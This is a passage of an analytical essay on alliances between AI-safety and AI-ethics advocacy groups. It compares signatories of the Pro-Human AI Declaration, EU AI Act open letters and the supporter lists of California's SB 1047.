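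The safety camp had a practical reason to seek these partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. A campaign that covers all three can reach people whom a campaign about extinction alone would miss. When the declaration came out, Tegmark presented superintelligence partly as a threat to employment, telling reporters that it could by definition replace every human job (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). A union can support a ban for that reason without taking any view on extinction.

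The unions had their own reasons. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but couldn't attend. She told Nguyen that her union could put only limited pressure on legislators by itself, and that they would take more notice if it joined with religious groups and people from the other side of politics. Heaney and Leifeld's findings on bipartisan coalitions in health lobbying are consistent with this. Weingarten also said that the union and the institute had been working along similar lines "for quite a while without knowing it". By her account, they had worked separately because they didn't know about each other's work, not because they disliked each other.

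### Who signed the declaration, and who didn't

On 12 May 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed about 300 organisations, excluding duplicates. In March, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* had reported just over 40. Many of the later additions are small businesses, including a music company and a travel website, so the total is a poor measure of political weight.

The list includes three groups from the safety camp: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The last two campaign against the development of superintelligence. The list also includes the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Encode and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Nguyen's article originally listed the AFL-CIO itself, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, but later carried a correction because the federation and its Tech Institute are separate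 bodies.

AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society do not appear on the May list, and none of them is known to have explained why. The guest list for New Orleans is private, so it isn't known whether Tegmark invited them. The Center for AI Safety is not among the listed organisations either, even though three of its employees signed as individuals and its newsletter covered the declaration without criticism. A leading safety organisation can be absent for reasons other than hostility to the safety camp, so an ethics organisation can be too.

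All three of the missing ethics organisations had signed the People's AI Action Plan the previous July. The AI Now Institute and its partners launched it as a counterweight to Trump's plan for AI. Its published list of 88 members includes no organisation from the safety camp. The plan and the declaration look like rival texts, one for each camp, although both oppose the power of large technology companies.

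The lists aren't sealed off from each other, however. Ten organisations joined both:

- American Federation of Teachers
- AI for the People
- California Initiative for Technology and Democracy
- Demand Progress Education Fund
- Economic Security Project
- Open MIC
- Public Citizen
- Tech Justice Law Project
- TechEquity
- Tech Oversight Project

Ten organisations are on both lists and roughly 380 are on at least one, an overlap of about 3%. The declaration's many small signatories lower this figure, which could not have exceeded about 30% even if every member of AI Now's July coalition had signed. About one in nine of the coalition's members also signed the declaration, which the Future of Life Institute had organised, and this share is more informative than the overlap.

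Most of the coalition's ten signatories to the declaration are unions, consumer groups and campaigners on economic power. On a strict classification, only AI for the People, which works on race and technology, belongs to the ethics camp. On a generous classification, all ten count, as do Common Cause, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, making at least thirteen. The generous figure supports the claim that civil society groups will work with the safety camp, but it is weaker evidence about the people who had attacked the pause letter.

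The demands differ, too. In their July announcement, AI Now and its partners objected to AI in policing and immigration enforcement, and to pollution from data centres. They wanted the people most affected to be able to rule out some technologies entirely. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination, policing, immigration or the environment, and the July announcement doesn't mention superintelligence or legal personhood for machines. Even an ethics organisation with complete goodwill towards the declaration's organisers could find its main work missing from the text.

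It might also have objected to Bannon, who is listed near the top of the individual endorsers, because a group that defends immigrants has reasons to avoid him that have nothing to do with AI safety. But Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers signed a text that he also endorsed, and their differences with him are much wider than a dispute over research priorities. Their signatures are the best evidence in these letters that hostility doesn't always prevent joint signatures. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the two organisations only had to share a list with Bannon, and might refuse to plan a campaign with him.

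### Meredith Whittaker, from 2023 to 2026

Whittaker signed the declaration as an individual. The list gives her title at the Signal Foundation, but the foundation is not among the signing organisations. She is the clearest case of a prominent critic from 2023 signing a text from the safety camp, and her signature can be compared with three years of her public remarks.

In May 2023 Meredith Whittaker dismissed Hinton's warnings about AI wiping out humanity. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she likened such fears to children scaring one another with ghost stories, and argued that the real danger was a handful of corporations deciding what AI would do and whom it would serve. She was also angry with Hinton personally. She said he hadn't supported her, Gebru or Mitchell when they took risks at Google, and she noticed that the public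 listened to him after ignoring women who had raised concerns earlier. This is the strongest sign of group feeling in her record, though it stems from a specific grievance about who supported colleagues at Google, not from Hinton's membership of a camp.

A month later she told Context that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk, as they built power and made demands, and that privacy law and labour organising offered the best chance of restraining the companies. A declaration supported by the teachers' and actors' unions fits that view better than a one-sentence statement signed by Sam Altman.

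From 2024, Whittaker's warnings focused on privacy. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) reported her alarm at Recall, a Microsoft feature that would take regular screenshots of a user's activity. She called it a "dangerous honeypot for hackers", though she accepted that AI had some value. In February 2025 she told a panel in Paris that AI in the hands of a few powerful companies posed a "pretty profound threat" to online privacy, according to The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025). By November she was describing AI agents, which act on a user's behalf across different apps, as an existential threat to secure messaging. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), she said that building them into devices threatened "not only Signal" but the safety of other software.

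So her organisation's interest in restraining AI companies had grown, because an agent that can read a person's screen can read their encrypted messages, which would defeat the purpose of Signal. The declaration includes some relevant protections, namely rights over personal data and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems. But if she had signed in exchange for help with Signal's problem, it would probably also include a principle on encryption or on what an agent may read, and it has neither.

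Her beliefs about power seem to have changed little. In a February 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, she argued that even open-source AI leaves the concentration of data, labour and infrastructure intact, and that rhetoric about it obscures what the systems can do. The declaration she signed the next month opposes monopolies and requires companies to be honest about what their systems can and can't do, so she could support much of it without revising anything she had said in 2023.

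The superintelligence clause asks for a ban on building superintelligent machines, which might not be expected of someone who thought fears of them were largely made up. Perhaps she had come to take the danger more seriously. But the clause fits her 2023 complaint that the signatories would not stop developing AI, since it would make them stop developing at least one kind. She would also lose nothing from a ban on something she considers a fantasy, and she only had to agree with the spirit of the text.

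The remaining possibility is a new shared label. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, spoke of a "pro-human" future at the January meeting. The label therefore predates the public list, but it seems to have spread with the project instead of bringing the partners to it. Weingarten described the coalition as an alliance of political opponents. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that if they got AI wrong, they would lose the chance to argue about everything else, which suggests that they expected to go back to arguing. None of Whittaker's remarks from before March 2026 depends on her thinking of herself as pro-human.

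The simplest explanation is that her beliefs stayed the same and the new text was closer to them. The Future of Life Institute had excluded the executives whose signatures she had mocked and added corporate power and privacy to its demands. This favours the belief account over the identity account, though Signal's interests also help explain her signature. A single signature is weak evidence, and she might give a different reason if asked.

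### Hostility or different demands

Among the reactions to the 2023 letters, the two that best fit the identity account are the DAIR reply's treatment of the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist group and Whittaker's anger at Hinton. But in both cases the critics also disagreed with the other side about what governments and companies should worry about first. Without any group feeling, they would probably still have refused to sign either letter, though more politely.

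The two coalition texts of 2025 and 2026 are closer to what the identity account predicts, because both camps wanted restraints on the same companies but their leading organisations appeared on separate lists. However, the texts overlapped only partly, they were launched eight months apart, and each organiser may have contacted the groups it already knew. Ten organisations appeared on both lists and had no visible difficulty with either organiser. If group loyalty matters in this field, it seems to affect a few organisations at the centre of the quarrel, not the unions and consumer groups around them.

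For that small number, it remains unclear whether hostility prevents joint signatures. Neither AI Now nor DAIR joined the Future of Life Institute on any of these texts as an organisation, and none of the texts gave them everything they wanted. A more informative test would be a letter that asked for something they already supported, with no superintelligence clause and no claim about extinction. The April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI and the September 2026 letter to the Senate are closer to that test because they concern narrow measures rather than declarations of principles.

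## The EU AI Act: do partners change with the measure?

Lawmakers in Brussels negotiated the EU AI Act from April 2021 to December 2023, then spent two and a half years arguing about how to apply it and which parts to weaken. Many of the same organisations wrote to them throughout, sometimes about general-purpose AI (GPAI) and sometimes about police surveillance or a public register of risky systems. An observer can therefore check whether an organisation's partners changed from one measure to the next.

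### The gap in the Commission's draft

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, attached most of the duties in its April 2021 draft to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The developer of a general-purpose model would have taken on these duties only by adapting the model for a high-risk use. If a small recruitment firm had built a CV-screening tool on an OpenAI model, the firm would have been responsible for training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had very few duties.

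The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and made closing this gap one of its main goals. In May 2022 it published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), with recommendations on four of the Act's articles. According to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022), ten European software associations called on the EU that September to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act altogether, warning that including it could hurt open-source developers.

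### The letter of October 2022

Four weeks later, ten organisations asked the European Parliament for the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) asked that GPAI developers meet the Act's high-risk requirements before selling their systems. Developers would have to manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation and test for accuracy and robustness. Companies using the systems would remain responsible for what they could control, such as human oversight.

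They argued that one model might support hundreds of products, so a flaw in it would reappear in all of them. The companies building those products could neither inspect the model properly nor change it. They also argued that only a few developers would have to comply, and that these developers could afford to.

Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports that the institute published the letter. Eight of the other nine signatories were digital rights and civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights (EDRi, an association of such groups), Access Now, and Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands. The ninth was The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. A strict classification would count only the institute as a safety organisation and put the other nine in neither camp, because the rights groups work on much besides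 AI. A generous one would also count The Future Society as a safety organisation and put the eight rights groups in the ethics camp.

The letter contains nothing about extinction or loss of control. Its examples of harm are extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias against Muslims and leaks of personal data. So a safety organisation had published a letter about the harms that mattered to its partners, and they had accepted its remedy. All three accounts can explain this, since both sides faced the same industry lobby and had not yet quarrelled over the pause letter. The rights groups also continued their own campaign. Eight days before the letter, a group of organisations had written to the EU's digital ministers about shortcomings in the governments' draft (Amnesty International, *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act*, 2022).

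### The brief of April 2023

The next joint text, Kak and Myers West's *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks* (2023), came out during the quarrel. DAIR had published its reply to the pause letter on 31 March 2023, and a catalogue entry for the new brief is dated 20 April, so the two appeared at most 20 days apart. The AI Now Institute named seven people who had led the work: two from AI Now, two from DAIR (Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna), one from Mozilla, one from Yale and one independent researcher.

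The brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), makes five recommendations.

1. **Define GPAI broadly.** A law written around chatbots would soon be out of date. It should also cover less fashionable models that others can adapt to risky uses, such as statistical models for predicting illness or allocating welfare.
2. **Recognise risks in the model itself.** Models had produced hate speech and repeated people's phone numbers and medical documents. A company that adapts a model inherits such faults and cannot fully repair them.
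3. **Regulate the whole product cycle.** Developers choose the data and the design, so a law that begins when somebody puts the model to use would let them profit from that use without any responsibility for it.
4. **Don't let developers escape with a disclaimer.** The member states' version of the Act exempted a developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this to privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data.
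5. **Avoid narrow tests.** Researchers had no settled way to evaluate these models. A facial recognition system can score well on average and still do much worse on racial minorities, so a law that required one benchmark might only produce a box-ticking exercise.

The 63 individual signatories included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, six researchers from GovAI and David Krueger, a safety researcher at Cambridge. On a strict count, these eight were the signatories from the safety camp. Including four people from The Future Society raises the total to twelve. Olle Häggström, who later wrote about the camps' troubled relations, also signed.

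Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, from the AI ethics side, signed this brief alongside Hendrycks. Within weeks, both were publicly dismissing his organisation's statement on extinction. They agreed with Hendrycks that OpenAI should not be able to avoid European law with a disclaimer, though they disagreed with him about what the world should worry about most.

Gebru and colleagues made agreement easier by keeping the brief narrow. They mentioned "deeper concerns" about the Act, such as its reliance on private standards bodies, but set them aside. Stix and Maas had recommended much the same approach two years earlier. A safety researcher could support duties on developers because a future model might be dangerous, even though Gebru and colleagues justified those duties by citing hate speech and privacy.

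The public quarrel continued. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, which announced a text that safety researchers had signed, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, credited Gebru with the point that people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype". DAIR had made the same complaint about the pause letter, so Surman was probably criticizing that letter.

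This is the strongest evidence against the identity account among the 2023 texts. Two people who had publicly attacked the safety camp's ideas, or their colleagues, led it, and people from the safety camp still signed. However, the safety researchers signed as individuals. The nine institutions listed include AI Now, DAIR, AlgorithmWatch and Data & Society, but no safety organisation. The Future of Life Institute, the target of DAIR's reply, is not on the list in any form, and nobody has reported whether the organisers asked it to sign. Some people may also have agreed to sign before the quarrel started.

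### Similar demands in separate papers

That summer the institute published its own position, *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), which asked for several of the same things as the April brief. This seems to fit the identity account, which predicts rival texts with nearly identical demands. But Mozilla, which had helped lead the April brief, also wrote to the negotiators on its own, in *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023).

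| Issue | April brief | Future of Life Institute, July | Mozilla, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of GPAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duties on the original developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No escape by disclaimer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | No narrow benchmarks; wide consultation | Assessment by an outside body | Experts without industry ties |
| Checks on who uses a model and how | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
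| Open-source models | Not mentioned | Covered by the same definition | Lighter, proportionate duties |

Organisations write separate papers to add points their partners may not accept. The institute wanted developers to check on their customers, as banks do, partly because it feared people would use models to make chemical or biological weapons. Mozilla wanted lighter treatment for small open-source projects, though it insisted it wasn't seeking an exemption for its own products. The disagreement over open models matches Mozilla's interests and beliefs more closely than any division between the safety and ethics camps.

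### Two letters at the end of 2023

By late 2023 the negotiations had reached the trilogue, the closed talks in which the Commission, the Parliament and the member states settle a final text. France, Germany and Italy were blocking rules on the development of foundation models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed intense lobbying by technology companies, whose chief executives had travelled to Europe to meet heads of state.

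About two weeks before the expected decision, twelve organisations wrote to the negotiators in a letter hosted by the online campaigning network Avaaz, *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. They demanded that the Act keep compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation studies how a high-risk system could harm people's rights before using it, and require them of companies as well as public bodies. They also demanded that negotiators reject the idea that voluntary codes were enough to regulate GPAI. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Corporate Europe Observatory, the public service union EPSU and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties).

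The two demands came from different campaigns. The institute had worked on GPAI since 2022, whereas more than sixty groups, including EDRi, Amnesty International and Access Now, had asked for mandatory impact assessments in September, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments*. A safety organisation was now openly supporting a rights demand alongside its own in the same letter, which is consistent with a trade of support under the interest account.

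Nobody has described such a bargain, though, and the signatories gave a reason to want both measures. A general-purpose model can end up in almost any product, so whoever deploys it needs to check how it will affect people in that use. The institute had also written in July that GPAI amplifies discrimination, so it may have believed in both measures.

On 8 December a much larger group signed EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023). The 70 organisations and 34 individuals opposed any deal that would legalise discriminatory police AI. They objected to mass biometric surveillance, predictive policing, "lie detectors" at borders, national security exemptions, and the export of systems banned in Europe. They didn't mention GPAI. No major safety organisation signed, although the hard-to-place Center for AI and Digital Policy did, and Whittaker signed as an individual.

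Liberties is the only organisation that signed both letters. One letter has 12 signatories and the other has 70, which makes 81 distinct organisations and an overlap of 1 ÷ 81, or about 1%. The highest possible overlap, if all 12 had signed both letters, was about 17%. Other letters help show whether 1% is unusual.

| Text compared with EDRi's letter of December 2023 | Organisations | On both | Overlap | Highest possible |
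|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, October 2022 | 10 | 8 | 11% | 14% |
| AI Now, DAIR and Mozilla brief, April 2023 | 9 | 2 | 3% | 13% |
| Avaaz letter, late 2023 | 12 | 1 | 1% | 17% |
| EDRi letter against the AI Omnibus, April 2026 | 41 | 25 | 29% | 59% |

EDRi's letter shares far more signatories with a text published by the Future of Life Institute than with the brief led by the ethics camp's best-known organisations. The institute's presence therefore can't explain the low overlap with the Avaaz letter. The organisations that led the brief were mostly American and had less reason to work on European policing.

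The institute's absence from EDRi's letter is equally weak evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory, EPSU and the research group AI Forensics did not sign it either, but all three later signed with EDRi. The two letters had different demands and organisers, and it is not known whether EDRi invited any of the Avaaz signatories.

### What critics thought of the institute's lobbying

Politico examined the institute's work in Brussels in late 2022. According to a summary by the Armenian outlet NEWS.am, some people feared that the institute would distract attention from more pressing problems, but most agreed that its three-person team had been effective. Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called the team "rather pragmatic" and knowledgeable, though sometimes too worried about the technology. The article also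 discussed the institute's funding from Elon Musk and its links to effective altruism.

Corporate Europe Observatory's conduct is more useful evidence, because Zenner wasn't an ethics advocate and the critics in that summary are unnamed. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the watchdog accused technology companies of using covert groups and experts they had funded to weaken the Act. Its staff look for industry influence behind independent-sounding organisations, yet by the end of that year they had signed a letter with the institute. They evidently didn't think the institute's donors ruled it out as a partner on that letter, although they may have disliked its other work.

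AlgorithmWatch has criticised the ideas behind the institute without rejecting its whole subject. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks matter, but finds weaknesses in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to the social effects of AI. It objects to the attention that superintelligence receives while capable models already need governing. The following April, the organisation's head of journalism was harsher about AI companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The article contrasts them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to the threat of regulation by asking for more research, whereas AI companies were flooding the debate with possible future risks.

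A safety organisation that wants binding rules could read the 2026 article as an attack on its opponents or on its own main argument. Despite distrusting that argument, AlgorithmWatch had signed the April 2023 brief with several people who take it seriously.

### The fight over the Code of Practice

The final Act did put duties on GPAI developers, and required those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It left the details to a voluntary code, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. One of these parties, Meta, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

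In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts divided systemic risks into two lists. Developers would have to assess risks on the main list, such as loss of control. Risks to fundamental rights moved to an appendix of risks that developers could choose to consider, along with the creation of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) traced the change to a narrow reading of the Act, which counted a risk as systemic only if it arose from a model's most advanced capabilities, and bias and invasions of privacy don't require those.

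The draft thus separated the camps' interests fairly clearly. A safety organisation that cared only about its own goals could have accepted it, or even welcomed a code with fewer distractions from catastrophic risk. Yet The Future Society and Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that also works on advanced AI, joined rights groups in protesting. They signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) alongside groups including ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz, the children's rights group 5Rights and the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology.

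The signatories answered three arguments for the new draft. Its defenders said that the code should resemble the safety frameworks companies already used, but the signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks neglected human rights. The defenders also said that harms to rights arose in finished products. The signatories replied that the Act made model developers responsible for systemic risks regardless of others' duties. Finally, the defenders read "systemic" narrowly, but the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act had just rejected that reading in a letter of their own.

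This is probably the best evidence in the European record for the belief account, because the two organisations defended a provision that mattered more to their partners than to them. The interest account can also explain it, since they may have expected help with something else in return, or feared that a code which left out one kind of risk could later leave out another. The identity account explains it less well, though neither organisation is as closely tied to the safety camp as the Future of Life Institute, which didn't sign. EDRi didn't sign either, although the letter was about fundamental rights.

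Other critics of the draft acted separately. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) sent its own objections to the Commission's AI Office. On 25 June more than 40 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI scientist Stuart Russell and CAIDP, wrote to the Commission's president. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they warned that developers had cut back their safety testing, and called for mandatory third-party testing and a 100-person safety unit.

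It is less clear whether those signatories also defended fundamental rights. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* attributes a complaint about optional rights assessments to the whole coalition, but CAIDP presents the complaint as its own. Russell also sat on CAIDP's board, so a personal connection may explain that alliance better than any of the three accounts.

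The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the Code more balanced than the earlier drafts but still thought companies' interests had come before rights.

### From delay to the Digital Omnibus

By then the argument had moved to whether the Act should apply on time. On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individuals signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The Future Society signed alongside EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory. The Future of Life Institute did not sign, but one of its staff co-wrote an article published the next day, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), which also opposed a delay requested by 46 chief executives.

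Risto Uuk worked for the institute, and Laura Caroli later signed a letter with EDRi, so the two texts did not come from entirely separate groups. The texts also differed in scope. Caroli and Uuk defended the GPAI rules that were about to take effect, while EDRi's signatories defended the whole Act and criticised the Code as too friendly to industry. An organisation that wanted companies to adopt the Code might not have wanted to sign EDRi's text.

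The Commission proposed its changes that autumn in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Shortly before, 127 groups had signed Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, which defended privacy law as well as the AI Act. The signatories included seven of the twelve organisations from the Avaaz letter and all eight rights groups from the October 2022 letter, but neither the Future of Life Institute nor The Future Society.

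One Commission proposal would have let companies secretly exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. Under the Act, a company that decides its system isn't really high-risk must enter that decision in a public database. The proposal would have dropped this requirement, saving each company about €100 by the Commission staff's estimate. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reported that more than 50 organisations and experts objected early in 2026. In April, EDRi (2026) and 40 other organisations asked lawmakers to reject the AI part of the package, known as the AI Omnibus. No safety organisation is listed in either group.

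Rights and consumer groups didn't always act together either. Eurochild (2026) and other children's organisations wrote separately about the use of children's data to detect bias. The consumer federation BEUC had signed the letter about the database but complained separately about machinery, in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*.

They won part of what they wanted. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine organisations, the final text kept the database entry but removed the company's reasons from it, and preserved the impact assessments that the Avaaz signatories had defended in 2023. The text also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main framework and delayed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

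The Omnibus left the GPAI rules in place, as DLA Piper (2026) noted when the member states gave their final approval on 29 June. The safety camp therefore had much less to lose from it than EDRi's partners did. It focused on the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI rules from August 2026. *Bridging the Atlantic*, written by a researcher at the Future of Life Institute for The EU AI Act Newsletter, explains these powers. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed a letter asking the Commission to use them in full.

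### Four organisations across nine texts

The table tracks two organisations from each side, though EDRi counts as an ethics organisation only under a generous classification. "Yes" means the organisation itself signed.

| Text and subject | Future of Life Institute | The Future Society | EDRi | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: duties on GPAI developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
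| April 2023: the same, in more detail | No | Four staff only | No | Yes |
| Late 2023: impact assessments and GPAI | Yes | No | No | No |
| December 2023: police and biometric AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| March 2025: rights in the Code | No | Yes | No | No |
| July 2025: delay to the Act | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| November 2025: the Digital Omnibus | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Early 2026: the public database | No | No | Yes | Yes |
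| April 2026: the AI Omnibus | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute signed two of the nine texts, and none of its partners on the first joined it on the second. It shared one text with The Future Society and one with EDRi, while EDRi and The Future Society shared two. If group loyalty decided these alliances, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, which are both concerned with advanced AI, should have signed together more often than either did with EDRi.

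EDRi's partners changed much less. It signed with AlgorithmWatch five times, and 24 of the organisations that opposed police AI with it in 2023 also joined it against the AI Omnibus in April 2026. The identity account predicts this stability, but so does the belief account, because all five texts defended fundamental rights against companies or governments. EDRi is also a membership association that can send a draft to its members, many of whom would probably sign together whichever account were true.

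Safety organisations changed partners when the measure changed, and sometimes when it hardly changed. In late 2023 the institute was still working on GPAI, but all its partners were new. This fits the interest account better than the belief account, under which partners should change mainly when a new core question comes up. The simplest explanation, though, may be that Avaaz organised the second letter and asked the groups it knew.

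One fact favours the identity account. The institute and EDRi signed a text together five months before the pause letter, but they did not sign any of the eight later texts together. Resentment over the letter could explain this, but so could EDRi's move to police AI and then to the Omnibus, where the institute had less at stake. The Future Society was still able to join EDRi in 2025, so if resentment was the cause, it was directed at the institute rather than at everyone who worries about advanced AI.

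## US state bills: does each camp work for the other's measures?

Before each committee hearing on a bill, California legislative staff publish an analysis that names the bill's outside sponsors and lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition. These lists let us count how many organisations concerned with present harm backed two bills on catastrophic risk. It is harder to tell whether the safety camp backed bills on algorithmic discrimination.

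### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as many as developers had used for any model by mid-2024. A later version covered only those models whose computing also cost over $100 million. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

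The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April allowed penalties of up to 10% of what a developer had spent on building the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Legislators then amended the bill repeatedly over the summer, adding compulsory outside audits and wider protection for whistleblowers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), he agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology.

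### Who backed it, and who wanted changes

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, the campaigning arm of the Economic Security Project. Only the first counts as a safety organisation on a strict classification, and the other two fit neither camp. A looser classification would count two of the three as safety organisations and place the other on the ethics side.

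Each sponsor stressed a different part of the bill in its letter to the committee. The Center for AI Safety quoted its own statement on extinction. Encode Justice described the rules on testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. Economic Security accused Amazon, Google and Microsoft of controlling the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed.

The April list has 41 supporters, including the sponsors. Thirteen were safety organisations on a strict count, among them the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. A generous count adds Encode Justice, The Future Society, Gladstone AI and the Foresight Institute, for a total of 17. The ethics camp had no supporters on a strict count and four on a generous one: Economic Security, a district council of iron workers, the Californian group of the progressive network Indivisible, and ForHumanity,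 a nonprofit that writes audit rules for AI systems. Most of the other 20 supporters were start-ups, investors and small firms. All nine opponents were business or industry associations.

By June, SEIU California (the state council of a large service workers' union) and the Latino Community Foundation had joined the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of supporters. Five earlier names were gone, including the Future of Life Institute, the iron workers and an AI company called Imbue. These organisations may still have supported the bill but not registered again when it moved from the Senate to the Assembly. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still listed Imbue among the bill's backers after the veto.

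The June list of 19 outright opponents includes the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents traffic-barrier suppliers. Neither had an obvious stake in frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and these two probably agreed to add their names. A registered position can therefore depend on who circulated the letter as well as how much an organisation cares about the bill.

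The AI Now Institute, DAIR, Data & Society, Mozilla and the American Civil Liberties Union are not listed as supporters or opponents in April or June. Their absence doesn't show what they thought of the bill. The closest to an ethics-side critic in the record is Q8 Empowering Change, a nonprofit that promotes responsible and inclusive AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the committee analyses, Q8 objected that the bill focused on long-term catastrophe instead of immediate harm. DAIR had made much the same complaint about the pause letter a year earlier.

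Q8 nevertheless registered as "support if amended". It wanted the bill to focus on a public computing cluster, and asked for whistleblower protection, a right for individuals to sue, and a separation between companies' cloud and model businesses. Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, took the same position. It wanted independent reviews of developers' safety claims and a limited right for people harmed in a serious incident to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation registered the same position in June.

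All three behaved differently from the ethics researchers who rejected the 2023 letters. A committee invites amendments to a bill, but someone who dislikes part of an open letter can usually only sign it or stay away. Some of the apparent hostility in 2023 may have come from the open-letter format. The Assembly's amendments on audits and whistleblowers gave Oakland Privacy and Q8 part of what they had asked for, although individuals still had no general right to sue.

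### Why actors and women's groups joined

The coalition grew again in September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. In *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), The Verge published letters from three new supporters: SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union with 160,000 members; the National Organization for Women (NOW), with about 500,000; and Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office in California.

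Their usual work has little to do with biological weapons. SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly over the digital copying of actors, and NOW had supported bans on nonconsensual deepfakes. SB 1047 restricted neither practice. Even so, SAG-AFTRA's letter described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons before it mentioned deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. Fund Her warned that once developers had built an AI that could think independently, it would be too late for guardrails.

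NOW's president, Christian Nunes, gave two reasons for supporting the bill. Nunes said that experts had warned about the technology and that any disaster would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. Nunes also told The Verge that the bill was part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. The first reason combines a belief from the safety camp with a concern about inequality. The second is close to the shared belief about corporate power that some effective altruists had hoped would unite the camps.

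These explanations support the belief account only slightly, because an organisation lobbying a governor has good reason to use whatever argument might persuade him. SAG-AFTRA's timing is more informative. It had also endorsed a bill on digital replicas that was waiting for Newsom's signature. If it had backed SB 1047 only to win help with that bill, it could have stopped once he signed the protections it wanted.

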